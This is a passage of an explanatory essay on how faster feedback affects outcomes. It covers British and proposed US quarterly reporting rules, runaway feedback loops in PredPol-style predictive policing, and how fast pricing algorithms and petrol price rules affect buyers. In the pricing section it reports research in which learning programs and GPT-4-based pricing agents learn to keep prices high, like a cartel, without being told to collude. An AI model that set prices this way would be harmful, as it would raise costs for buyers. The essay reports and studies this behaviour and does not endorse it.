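From 2007 until 2014, British companies had to issue extra statements between their half-yearly reports. In *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2019) compared companies that the rule forced to start with companies that already issued such statements voluntarily. They found "virtually no impact" on investment, whether they measured capital spending, research or intangible assets. The global financial crisis began soon after the rule took effect, but leaving out 2008 to 2010 did not change the result.

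The British rule required much less than the American one. A company had to describe its financial position and any important events, but it didn't have to give sales or profits. The share of companies that published both figures between half-yearly reports fell from 16% in 2005 to 8% in 2010. Kraft and colleagues think this explains why the British results differ from their own, since investors can't punish a manager for a bad quarterly profit they never see.

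That explanation is plausible, and it would mean that frequent communication does no harm unless it includes a number to judge people by. But Nallareddy and colleagues also found no cut in investment among the companies that did publish figures. Few companies did, so they could have missed a modest effect. The American result may also apply only to the period studied.

Another study of European companies, by Ernstberger and others, found that quarterly reporting led managers to boost short-term results at the expense of long-term value. Nallareddy and colleagues question its data, saying that when a company published only half-yearly figures, the database used in the study could split them in two and record the halves as quarterly results.

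After Britain dropped the requirement, only 45 companies, or 9% of the sample, had stopped issuing the extra statements by October 2016. Those that stopped tended to lose coverage by financial analysts.

### The American proposal of 2026

The United States may soon relax its own quarterly reporting rule. In September 2025 President Trump called for an end to mandatory quarterly reports (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*). In May 2026 the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposed letting companies file half-yearly reports instead, though quarterly reports would remain the default (King & Spalding, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Allow Optional Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). The proposal had not become law by 24 November 2026. That day, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026)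 reported that a group of Wharton professors thought the proposal overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

The SEC argues, among other things, that mandatory quarterly reporting makes managers focus on short-term results, according to a summary by the research group CCMR (2026). Many investors disagree. In *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, Almazora (2026) reports that investment advisers and analysts warn half-yearly filing would widen information gaps and raise costs. The campaign group Keep It Quarterly counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed.

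In a survey of investors described in a letter on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 85% of respondents thought managers' incentives and pay mattered significantly more for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting frequency. The respondents were giving opinions about what drives managers, and they also want the reports, so the survey is weaker evidence than a comparison of what companies did.

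If the SEC adopts the rule, it may not provide a clean test either. Companies will choose how often to report, and those that choose half-yearly reports may already differ from the rest. They could also keep announcing profits every quarter, and would then face much the same pressure as before. The SEC's chairman, Atkins (2026), noted that the proposal would not affect how often companies issue earnings releases or hold calls with investors.

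### From people to software

Many of the distortions in these cases came from people protecting themselves, but software has no job to protect and does not try to avoid work. A program that directs patrols has no incentive to downgrade a burglary to trespass unless its designers let it edit the records and reward it for a lower count.

However, a program that optimizes a measure gives no weight to anything else unless its designers build that in, so in this sense the stakes are always high for software. By contrast, an officer in Eckhouse's model who values long-term work highly enough keeps doing it no matter how closely the supervisor watches.

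Software that learns by trial and error also gets more trials when results arrive more often. This matters less for people, because an officer who knows that a weekly meeting is coming can change his behaviour in advance. Evidence from police forces and companies could therefore understate what faster feedback does to an automated system.

The difficulty of telling slow work from no work carries over most directly, because it doesn't depend on people being afraid. Suppose an online service drops any new feature that shows no gain at its first check, and a good but slow feature has a 4% chance each week of starting to show a gain. The service will drop 96% of such features if it checks after a week, and 59% if it waits a quarter. It could look at the data every day and keep more of these features, as long as it waited longer before deciding.

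Software also usually depends on people whose careers are at stake. Officers write the crime reports that patrol software learns from, and commanders answer for the results. If faster figures lead to more frequent questioning of commanders, a department could get CompStat's distortions as well as any from the software. To avoid this, it could update the software daily but still question commanders only once a quarter.

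## Does daily updating make algorithmic policing run away?

PredPol was one of the first programs for directing police patrols. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it from an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks, according to The Markup (2021). Critics feared a runaway loop in which police would find crime where the program sent them, and the program would then send them back. PredPol redrew its patrol map for every shift, so if fast updating makes such loops worse, the effect should appear in PredPol.

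Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, describes the method. PredPol divided a city into boxes 500 feet square and estimated a crime rate for each:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

The sum covers past crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. The background rate μ reflects the box's long-run record, usually over the past year. Each crime is expected to set off θ further crimes, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. Suppose a box has a background rate of one crime every 100 days, each crime sets off 0.3 more on average, and the effect halves every week. The estimated rate is about four times the background rate right after a crime, and only about 15% above it a month later.

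In the large American city that Jabri studied, officers received the 24 highest-scoring boxes in each district and visited them between calls. The program used only the type, time and place of recorded crimes, so it predicted where police would record crime, a proxy for where crime happens.

### Two neighbourhoods and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) reduces the problem to one officer and two neighbourhoods. An urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each neighbourhood. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. He adds another ball of that colour if he finds a crime there, but he learns nothing about the neighbourhood he didn't visit.

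If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in the first neighbourhood is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on early luck. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in the first neighbourhood and 11% in the second, the second neighbourhood's share of patrols approaches 100% over time.

Earthquake prediction doesn't have this problem. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites the explanation that there are "seismographs everywhere", so scientists detect an earthquake wherever it happens.

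Whether the urn's result is a failure depends on the goal. A force that only wanted to find as many crimes as possible should send every patrol to the second neighbourhood. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, which would mean sending 52.4% of them there. Compared with an even split, sending every patrol to the second neighbourhood raises crimes found per 100 patrols from 10.5 to 11, but it leaves the first unpatrolled, so the urn would not reflect a later doubling of crime there.

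### How fast it runs away

The theorem describes the end state but not how long it takes to get there. If we ignore chance and start with ten balls of each colour, the numbers of balls n₁ and n₂ follow

n₂/10 = (n₁/10)^1.1,

and reaching them takes (n₁ − 10)/0.10 + (n₂ − 10)/0.11 patrols.

| Share of patrols in the second neighbourhood | Patrols needed | Time at one a day | Time at one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
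| 55% | 1,400 | 4 years | 2 months |
| 60% | 13,400 | 37 years | 18 months |
| 90% | 3.2 trillion | 9 billion years | 365 million years |

More frequent updating makes the process reach any given share sooner but doesn't change where it ends. In the urn model, though, every update comes with a patrol, so the hourly column also assumes 24 times as many patrols as the daily one. Updating a real police force's map more often doesn't give it more officers. If the officer patrolled once a day but refilled the urn only once a month, the result would be almost the same as with daily refilling, because the share moves by less than half a percentage point in the first month and more slowly after that.

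With such similar neighbourhoods, the runaway is also extremely slow. It speeds up if the rates differ more or if the system discards old data. Ensign and colleagues simulated discarding by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day, much as PredPol drops old records. They used estimated rates of drug use in two Oakland neighbourhoods, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. The neighbourhood with the higher rate should have received 56.7% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting nearly all of them.

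### Reports from residents, and a correction

Police also learn about crime when residents call them, and those calls don't depend on where officers are. Suppose reports make up a share w of the weight in the data, and residents report crime at its true rate. The first neighbourhood's long-run share of patrols, x, then solves

(1 − w)(λ₂ − λ₁)x² − [(1 − w)(λ₂ − λ₁) + w(λ₁ + λ₂)]x + wλ₁ = 0,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two crime rates. For rates of 10% and 11%, this gives the following results.

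| Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in the second neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

Even a small weight on reports prevents the extreme outcome, and equal weights nearly remove the error. The error is larger when crime rates differ more. In the Oakland example, equal weights give the busier neighbourhood about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%.

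The remaining error comes from counting the crimes officers discover without allowing for how hard they looked. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding some of those discoveries. If 90% of patrols go to one neighbourhood and 10% to the other, the system discards 90% of the crimes officers discover in the first and 10% of those they discover in the second. For every 100 patrols, each neighbourhood is then left with about 9 patrols' worth of discoveries (90 × 10% and 10 × 90%), so the two counts are comparable. The system keeps all reports from residents.

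They also tested the correction on a simulated PredPol that retrained every day on the previous 180 days of records. The predictions were noisy but varied around the right rates, whereas without the correction they fluctuated wildly between runs and did not settle at those rates. The correction only changes which records go into the program, so a police force could apply it without access to the program's code and still update daily.

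It can't correct skewed reports. If residents of one neighbourhood distrust the police and rarely call, the map will underestimate crime there even without a feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reports that Akpinar and colleagues found this in simulations of Bogotá.

### What would make speed matter

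Updating more often would itself matter if it also made the system discard records sooner. In the urn, balls disappear at a fixed rate per round. If rounds became hourly instead of daily and the rate stayed at 1%, a typical record would last about four days instead of 100. With so few records left, every patrol could end up in one neighbourhood by chance, even the safer one. PredPol avoided this by keeping records for a fixed period, however often it ran.

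Late reports are another possible reason. Jabri found large gaps between the time a burglary or car theft began and the time it was reported, while officers usually record what they discover on patrol immediately. The newest data therefore probably contain too many police discoveries and too few residents' reports. A program that relied mainly on yesterday's records would in effect give residents' reports less weight, which would move it up the table above. In PredPol, this would have affected the short-term part of the score more than the background rate.

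The urn model also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime. If patrols deter offenders, the timing of updates can matter, because the map may be updated before or after offenders change their behavior.

### The Oakland simulation

The best-known evidence for a runaway loop is a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They applied PredPol's published algorithm to Oakland's drug crime records from 2010, as Science News reports in *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. Oakland's police were not using the program.

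HRDAG's summary, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), reports that the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac also used public health surveys and census data to estimate where drug users lived, and found that drug use was much more widespread than police records suggested.

Most of that disparity existed before the algorithm ran, because most recorded drug crimes were already in the same neighbourhoods. A map drawn from those records and never updated would have sent police to much the same places. Lum and Isaac separately found a feedback loop. When they assumed that officers would discover extra crime in the places they visited, the algorithm increasingly favoured those places. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* points out that this finding doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use being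 right, since the loop would make even representative data unrepresentative.

However, drug crime is close to a worst case, because few people call the police to report drug possession and nearly all the records therefore come from police activity. The Los Angeles trial of the same algorithm covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims often report.

### When patrols prevent crime

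Jabri's study is the best evidence of what happened inside PredPol's boxes. Jabri used a change in the program's settings, because the program picked places where it expected more crime, and comparing those places with the rest of the city would be misleading. Until 20 November 2019, the program used data on car break-ins, car theft, robbery, assault and calls about gunshots. On that day, the police added burglaries of homes and businesses, which changed the boxes that officers received.

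PredPol kept computing the old map in the background, so Jabri could compare old-map boxes before the change, when officers received them, with old-map boxes afterwards, when they did not. She controlled for overlap between the two maps, lasting differences between boxes, and recent crime in each box. The official responsible for the program told her that the timing of the change was random, and the only difference officers saw was where the boxes were.

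Sending a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, counting each box once per day shift. That is nearly 30% of the average for such boxes. With 24 boxes in a district, it means about one fewer serious crime every two weeks. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about 6 incidents per 1,000 boxes. Crime also fell across each box and its eight neighbors combined, so it doesn't seem to have moved next door. Jabri had no data on where officers went, but calls about gunshots rose in the boxes on the map, which suggests that officers patrolled there.

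The benefits came with wider racial disparities in arrests. Arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell in the boxes, while arrests of Black people for those crimes hardly changed. Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to rise, though the evidence was weaker. Part of the first disparity could be because patrols deterred white offenders more than Black ones, or because officers treated the two groups differently. Arrest counts can't separate these explanations, but neither requires a feedback loop.

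Jabri's results also show that patrols can either strengthen or weaken the feedback loop. Suppose that, without patrols, 100 crimes would happen in a set of boxes. Patrols prevent 30, and officers discover a tenth of the remaining crimes that nobody reports.

| | Share that residents report | Recorded without patrols | Recorded with patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car theft | 80% | 80 | 57 |
| Drug possession | 2% | 2 | 8 |

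Patrols deter more car thefts than they discover, so the records fall, and the program lowers the boxes' scores and sends patrols elsewhere. For drug possession, the records quadruple, so the program sends more patrols even though less crime is happening. In Jabri's city, the program used both serious crime, which fell, and calls about gunshots, which rose. Serious crime changed more, so on balance the program probably moved patrols away from the boxes they had visited. Traffic incidents seemed to rise too, but the program didn't use them.

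A loop driven by deterrence won't run away, but it may withdraw patrols because they worked, since the program's data don't show that patrols caused the fall in crime. If crime then returns, the program sends them back. This resembles the delayed controller described earlier, and the effect depends on how far back the program's records go. A map based only on yesterday's crimes would keep moving patrols back and forth, while one based on a year of records would react slowly. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, suggest giving the program data on when and where officers patrolled, which could help it distinguish places with little crime from places where patrols are preventing it.

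### The field trials

Mohler and colleagues ran the Los Angeles trial described at the start. On each of 510 days across three police divisions, they randomly chose whether officers received boxes from the software or from a human crime analyst. In one division, they also compared the software's predictions with the analyst's on days when officers received neither. The software's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes and the analyst's 2.1%.

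The researchers report that patrols using the software reduced crime by 7.4%. That figure compares an average amount of patrolling with none, but the researchers did not assign patrol time at random. Officers visited boxes when they had time to spare, and they had less of it on days with more crime. Crime could therefore be lower on days with more patrolling even if patrols did nothing. The estimated effect was about half as large on analyst days, but given the margins of error, chance could easily explain the difference. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board.

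A daily update interval is a poor guide to how quickly a policy changes. In the trial, the software re-estimated its model every day, yet 97% of its boxes were in the same place the next day, and 62% were still there after 30 days. Only 27% of the analyst's boxes stayed in place from one day to the next, and 3% after 30 days. The people drawing maps by hand moved patrols much faster because they followed the latest crimes, while the software gave weight to a whole year of crimes.

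In *Does predictive policing lead to biased arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler compared arrests from the same trial and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of those arrested on software days and analyst days. This is some reassurance about the software's immediate effect, but the comparison could not detect a feedback loop that built up slowly, because crimes recorded on both kinds of day went into the same database. Any distortion would have affected the software's later maps, whichever map officers had been using.

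Trials elsewhere have had mixed results. In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) assigned 20 police districts to different uses of a crime-prediction program called HunchLab. Where a marked car patrolled the predicted areas for eight hours a day, property crime was 31% lower than expected. Using unmarked cars or only telling officers about the areas made no meaningful difference. Crimes were so rare in such small areas that the trial had little statistical power. In an earlier trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, which RAND evaluated, some districts used predictions and others used maps of recent crime. The R Street Institute notes that property crime was not meaningfully lower in the districts that used predictions.

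These trials varied who drew the map or how officers used it. None of them compared daily updates with monthly ones.

### From places to people

Stand-alone crime maps have become less common in the United States, but some agencies now use software to pick out drivers. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a 2025 Associated Press investigation that found the US Border Patrol scans licence-plate camera records and flags "suspicious" driving patterns for stops. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quoted a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull drivers over.

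If the results of these stops train the software, the feedback loop could be stronger than PredPol's. Police learn what is in a car only if they search it, and residents can't report contraband hidden in someone else's car. The data would therefore resemble Oakland's drug records more than Los Angeles's burglary records.

Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that British police forces plan to share much more data and are developing AI tools with Palantir to analyse the contents of phones. The campaign group Liberty says in *Demand Limits on Police AI* that British police already use software to predict where crime will happen and who will commit it. Liberty wants binding rules on the data that police can use, independent testing before and during use, and a regulator.

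Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban covers predictions about people, so police can still use maps that predict where crime will happen. Neither the ban nor Liberty's demands would limit how often a system updates.

### Biased data, overfitting or speed?

Biased data seems to explain most of the unequal patrolling in the Oakland simulation, and police attention is uneven even without prediction software. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tracked the phones of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities. Officers spent 0.36% more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point in its share of Black residents. The disparity remained after the researchers controlled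 for population density, income and crime-driven demand for policing.

The discovery loop adds proxy overfitting to the bias already in the records. Patrols move toward places where they produce more records, but match the actual pattern of crime less closely. The amount of overfitting depends mainly on the type of crime. It could be large for drug possession or car searches, but for burglary and car theft, residents' reports and deterrence both counteract it.

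Semsar and colleagues simulated how such distortions develop in Baltimore. They redrew three kinds of map every day for 300 days: PredPol's, a traditional hot-spot map based on the past month, and a hot-spot map based on at least a year. They tested each kind in eight scenarios, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without residents' reports, and with all crimes or only serious assaults.

PredPol was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight scenarios, and in five it had the smallest gap in police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods. But under PredPol, patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods over time in all eight scenarios, compared with six under the one-month map and three under the map with the longest history. When PredPol used records of all crimes, it mostly shifted patrols toward white neighbourhoods, contrary to what critics expected. When it used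 records of serious assaults, it shifted them toward Black neighbourhoods.

All three maps were updated equally often, so the differences came from how much history each used and how heavily it weighted recent crimes. The simulation left out deterrence and treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crime there was, so it can't show how large the effect would be on real streets.

On this evidence, daily updating by itself probably causes very little of the harm. A monthly map drawn from the same records would start with the same bias, and officers would feed the same discoveries back into it. On the relative-speed view, daily maps should do no more harm than monthly ones if patrols move equally far over a year. That prediction fits the models and the Los Angeles data, but nobody has tested it directly. The larger danger comes from a program that quickly discounts old records or relies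 on the newest ones, and police are more likely to choose such a program if they want the map to respond to last night's crimes.

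## Do faster pricing algorithms harm buyers?

Online shops sell identical products but change their prices at very different speeds, so researchers can compare fast and slow pricing within one market. Higher prices hurt buyers, but they don't show that a seller has overfitted a proxy, since the seller may have wanted them.

For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) recorded the hourly prices of seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. They identify the sellers only by letter in their results.

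| Retailer | When it changes prices | Average price of identical products, compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | |
| B | At any hour | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, in the early morning | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 33% higher |

The two fastest retailers, A and B, also seem to watch the slower ones. In the three days after retailer D changed a product's price, A made 0.8 more changes (13%) to its own price for that product than in weeks when D left its price alone. B made 0.3 more (34%). The extra changes came after D's and not before, so a common cause such as a jump in demand probably doesn't explain them.

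Speed may not cause the price gaps, because the five retailers can differ in many other ways. Brown and MacKay estimated each retailer's fixed costs of shipping and distribution by comparing small and large packs of the same medicine, and found that these costs were not the main reason for the gaps. They acknowledge that demand may also differ between retailers. For example, a pharmacy chain's customers might compare prices less.

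### Why a fast rival softens competition

A rival that can undercut any price within minutes might be expected to push prices down. An example from Brown and MacKay shows why it can do the opposite. Suppose two shops sell similar products, and each shop's sales are

q = 1 − (its own price) + (its rival's price),

with prices in dollars above cost. If a shop takes its rival's price p as fixed, its most profitable price is (1 + p)/2. When both shops set their prices at the same moment, they settle at $1 each and each earns $1.

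Now suppose shop 2 can change its price at once, while shop 1 has to wait a week. Shop 1 knows that shop 2 will answer any price p₁ with (1 + p₁)/2, so it expects to earn

p₁ · (1 − p₁ + (1 + p₁)/2) = p₁ · (3 − p₁)/2.

Shop 1 earns the most by charging $1.50, and shop 2 responds by charging $1.25. Both shops earn more than before, and the average markup over cost that buyers pay rises by 34%.

If shop 2's price stayed at $1.25, shop 1 could cut its own price and raise its profit from $1.125 to about $1.27. But shop 2 would soon cut its price too, and shop 1's profit would fall to about $1.05, so shop 1 has no reason to cut its price first. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe slower rivals in this position as having "given up" on competing on price, although nobody has colluded.

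The next table uses their formula to show what happens at other speeds, if customers arrive evenly through the week.

| Updates by the fast shop for each update by the slow one | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 2 | $1.20 | $1.10 | $1.08 | $1.21 |
| 7 (daily against weekly) | $1.40 | $1.20 | $1.12 | $1.44 |
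| 168 (hourly against weekly) | $1.50 | $1.25 | $1.12 | $1.56 |

Only the ratio of the two speeds matters here, as the relative-speed view predicts. The slow shop is the leader in the theorem described earlier, and the fast shop is the follower. Daily updates by the fast shop produce most of the price increase, and hourly updates add little. If both shops updated hourly, prices would fall back to $1, as they would if both updated weekly.

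Buyers would therefore gain if the slow shop became as fast as its rival, but the slow shop's profit would fall from $1.12 to $1.00. Brown and MacKay conclude that when firms can choose how often to change prices, they will tend to choose different speeds.

To estimate the effect in the allergy market, they fitted a larger model to the five retailers' prices and market shares, then calculated what would happen if all five set prices simultaneously. Compared with that case, the existing differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid) by 4%. The model assumes that fast rivals soften competition, so it can only estimate the size of the effect if that is true. But its estimate gives a better idea of the possible harm than the 30% gap between retailers, since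 a buyer who dislikes the weekly retailers' prices can go to retailer A.

### When every seller's software reacts

Equal speeds protect buyers in the two-shop example only if each shop keeps recalculating its best price. Suppose instead that each shop's software charges $1 plus a third of the rival's price, and that neither shop revises this formula for a long time. Both prices settle at $1.50, which is what a cartel would charge, and each shop earns $1.50. If one shop dropped its formula and charged $1.20, the other's price would fall to $1.40, and the first shop's profit would fall to $1.44.

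Buyers here pay more even though both shops are equally fast, which counts against the relative-speed view. A defender could reply that the prices change quickly while the formula behind them changes slowly, as with Uber's surge pricing, and that this gap causes the harm. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to test, because outsiders can't see when a formula changes, only when prices do.

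Brown and MacKay also show that high prices are not inevitable in this model, because suitable formulas could hold prices at almost any level, including a low one. But when they simulated shops that experimented with their formulas and kept the profitable changes, most ended up charging more than the competitive price.

Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* notes that even small sellers can buy software from outside companies that automatically adjusts their prices in response to their rivals'. One such company advertised a reaction time of 90 seconds.

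Economists have worried more about software that learns to collude. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues published simulations in which simple learning programs competed by setting prices. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other retaliated by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

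The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, so the time they would need in a real market depends on how often they change prices. A pair that needed 500,000 rounds would take about 1,370 years with daily price changes, 57 years with hourly changes and just under a year with changes every minute. Companies could shorten this by training the software in a simulated market first, but the real rival might behave differently from the simulated one.

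Later researchers doubted that the result would carry over to real markets. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues examined how the programs worked and saw no immediate reason for alarm. John Asker and colleagues found that prices were much lower when the programs also calculated what they would have earned at prices they had not tried. But language models seem to avoid the long learning period. In experiments that Sara Fish and colleagues published in 2024, pricing agents built on GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's, reached high prices within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went.

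The main evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues could not observe which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They estimated in 2020 that, in places with two competing stations, margins rose by 28% when both had adopted the software and did not change when only one had. Margins began to rise about a year after both had adopted it.

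This fits poorly with the first two-shop example, in which a single fast shop is enough to raise prices. Brown and MacKay themselves suggest that the German stations either colluded or both used software that reacted automatically. We would expect the year's delay if the programs had to learn, though managers may instead have taken that long to adjust the settings. An evaluation that ended after six months would have found no harm.

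### Rules that limit price changes

If fast pricing harms buyers, slowing it down should help them. Several governments have tried this with petrol.

Western Australia has the strictest rule. Since 2001, stations there have had to submit the next day's price each afternoon and keep it for 24 hours. They all set prices at the same time and can't react to each other within the day, which gives the lowest prices in the two-shop example. Yet David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found in *Learning to Coordinate* (2019) that stations in Perth managed to raise their margins together. The market leader, BP, gradually established a pattern of price jumps every Thursday, and its rivals learned to follow. The slow loop that prevented quick reactions also made each station's intentions easy to see. The two-shop example leaves out this possibility because its shops don't learn from earlier weeks.

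Austria limits when fuel stations can raise prices but lets them cut prices at any time. According to VOL.AT's *Austria Extends Fuel Price Regulation Until 2028*, stations could raise prices only at the start of the day from mid-2009, and the government moved the permitted time to noon in 2011.

Researchers disagree about whether the Austrian rule lowers prices. *Price Effects of the Austrian Fuel Price Fixing Act* (Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert, 2021) estimated what Austrian prices would have been without the rule. It found that the rule lowered prices, especially for petrol, according to a summary in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026). *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* (Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2025) also reports that prices initially fell after the 2011 change. But in a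 laboratory market that Haucap and Müller ran in 2012, the rule tended to raise both prices and profits.

In March 2026, after the Iran war had pushed up fuel prices, Austria went further and allowed increases on only three days a week (Austrian Parliament's *Maßnahmen zur Dämpfung der Treibstoffpreise*). Within weeks it also capped margins, so the effect of the slower schedule will be hard to measure.

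Germany introduced its own noon rule on 1 April 2026. Before then, stations changed their prices more than 20 times a day, with seven or eight price cycles between morning and night. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. It defined the margin as the pre-tax price minus the wholesale price in the Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp area.

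Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre, or roughly €3.60 on a 50-litre tank once value-added tax is included. The increase peaked at about 8 cents in the first week and then settled at just under 6 cents. It was smallest in the early morning and largest just after noon, and slightly smaller at large chains than at independent stations. Diesel margins had been swinging widely before the rule began, and the researchers found no clear effect on them.

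The rule applied to every station from the same day, so Jung and colleagues had no unaffected stations for comparison. Oil markets were also in turmoil, and Easter fell in the first week. The researchers controlled for wholesale prices and holidays, but they call their results preliminary. Four weeks is also too short to show whether competition would later bring margins down.

Denter suggests why limiting price increases might raise prices. A station that sets a low price in a quiet hour can't raise it when the road gets busy, so it starts higher. For example, suppose a station with no competitors would charge 3 cents above cost in quiet hours and 5 cents in busy ones. If the day starts quietly, the second half has a 50% chance of being busy, and the station can't raise its price later, its best opening margin is about 3.7 cents.

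In this example, though, the average price does not change. The station charges more in the quiet hours but less in the busy ones, and Denter shows that buyers gain overall. Average prices go up in the model only when demand varies so much that the station opens at a price nobody will pay in the quiet hours so that it can charge more later. German stations kept selling petrol all day, so this probably isn't what happened in April. Another possibility, which Jung and colleagues mention, is that a single daily increase at a known time makes it easier for stations to raise prices together, which would resemble what happened in Perth.

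Later reports from Germany are no more encouraging. The government's first review found that stations now change prices only six or seven times a day and prices are steadier, but fuel has probably not become cheaper (Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*). The federal cartel office recorded many departures from the rule, which state authorities are examining (Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel*). By September 2026 opposition to the rule was growing, led by Schleswig-Holstein (dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel*, 2026). The question of abolishing it had reached the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states (ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?*, 2026).

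Each of these rules does more than slow the same loop. The Austrian and German rules slow price increases but not cuts, and they make all stations raise prices at the same moment. Under Western Australia's rule, every station also learns what its rivals charge. We can therefore infer little from this evidence about what would happen if a shop just updated its prices less often, but it shows that fewer price changes don't guarantee lower prices.

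Other laws on pricing software mostly concern agreements between sellers or the use of personal data. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. Since November 2025, New York has required sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, and another New York law restricts software that coordinates rents. Sellers in the European Union have had to tell consumers since 2022 when an automated system has personalised a price. A retailer that uses its own software to react to a rival's public prices breaks none of these rules. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay and Weinstein, 2022) argues that this kind of pricing can harm buyers even in competitive markets, and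 proposes legal responses.

### When the seller loses too

Most of this harm is not proxy overfitting, because a retailer whose software raises its profits by 10% would not want a different policy even if it saw all the consequences. Giving the retailer better data on its profits would not help buyers, but more competition might.

A seller does overfit a proxy if it judges each price by the day's profit and loses customers over the following year. Eric Anderson and Duncan Simester found evidence of such losses in *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (2010), a report of a randomized experiment on more than 50,000 customers over 28 months. Customers bought less from a retailer after seeing it sell a product for less than they had paid, and the effect was largest among its most valuable customers.

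A retailer that looked only at sales of the discounted product would have missed this. The experiment did not vary how often prices changed, but a shop that changes them every day gives its customers more chances to discover that they overpaid. But customers may get used to frequent changes, as air travellers have, and stop taking offence.

A simple calculation shows how far a quick test can mislead. Suppose a shop buys a product for $6 and sells it for $10 to 100 customers a day, for a daily profit of $400. It then tries a price of $11.

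| | Customers a day | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Old price | 100 | $400 |
| New price, first day | 97 | $485 |
| New price, a year later | 75 | $375 |

The test shows a gain of 21%, but the eventual result is a loss of 6%. The error comes from using an early outcome, and it would be the same if the shop ran only one test a year. Speed makes it worse if the software responds to the first day's gain by trying $12 the next day. By the time the loss of customers appears in the figures, the price may be far above $11, and some of those customers will have settled on another shop and won't return when the price falls.

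The shop could avoid this by keeping some products or regions at the old price for a year and comparing how many customers come back. It could still change its other prices every day. But a manager who has just reported a 21% gain may not want to wait that long.

Sometimes fast pricing fails so badly that no seller benefits. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon sellers who each based their price for a book about flies on the other's price. One charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, perhaps to undercut it slightly, and the other charged 1.270589 times its rival's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million.

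Each seller used the other's price as a proxy for what the book was worth, but that price stopped being informative once the other seller was doing the same. From a starting price of $50, the climb would take about 55 rounds. Either seller would have had almost two months to notice if prices updated daily, but less than an hour if they updated every minute.

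## Do quick reactions predict what users value later? Recommenders and chat assistants

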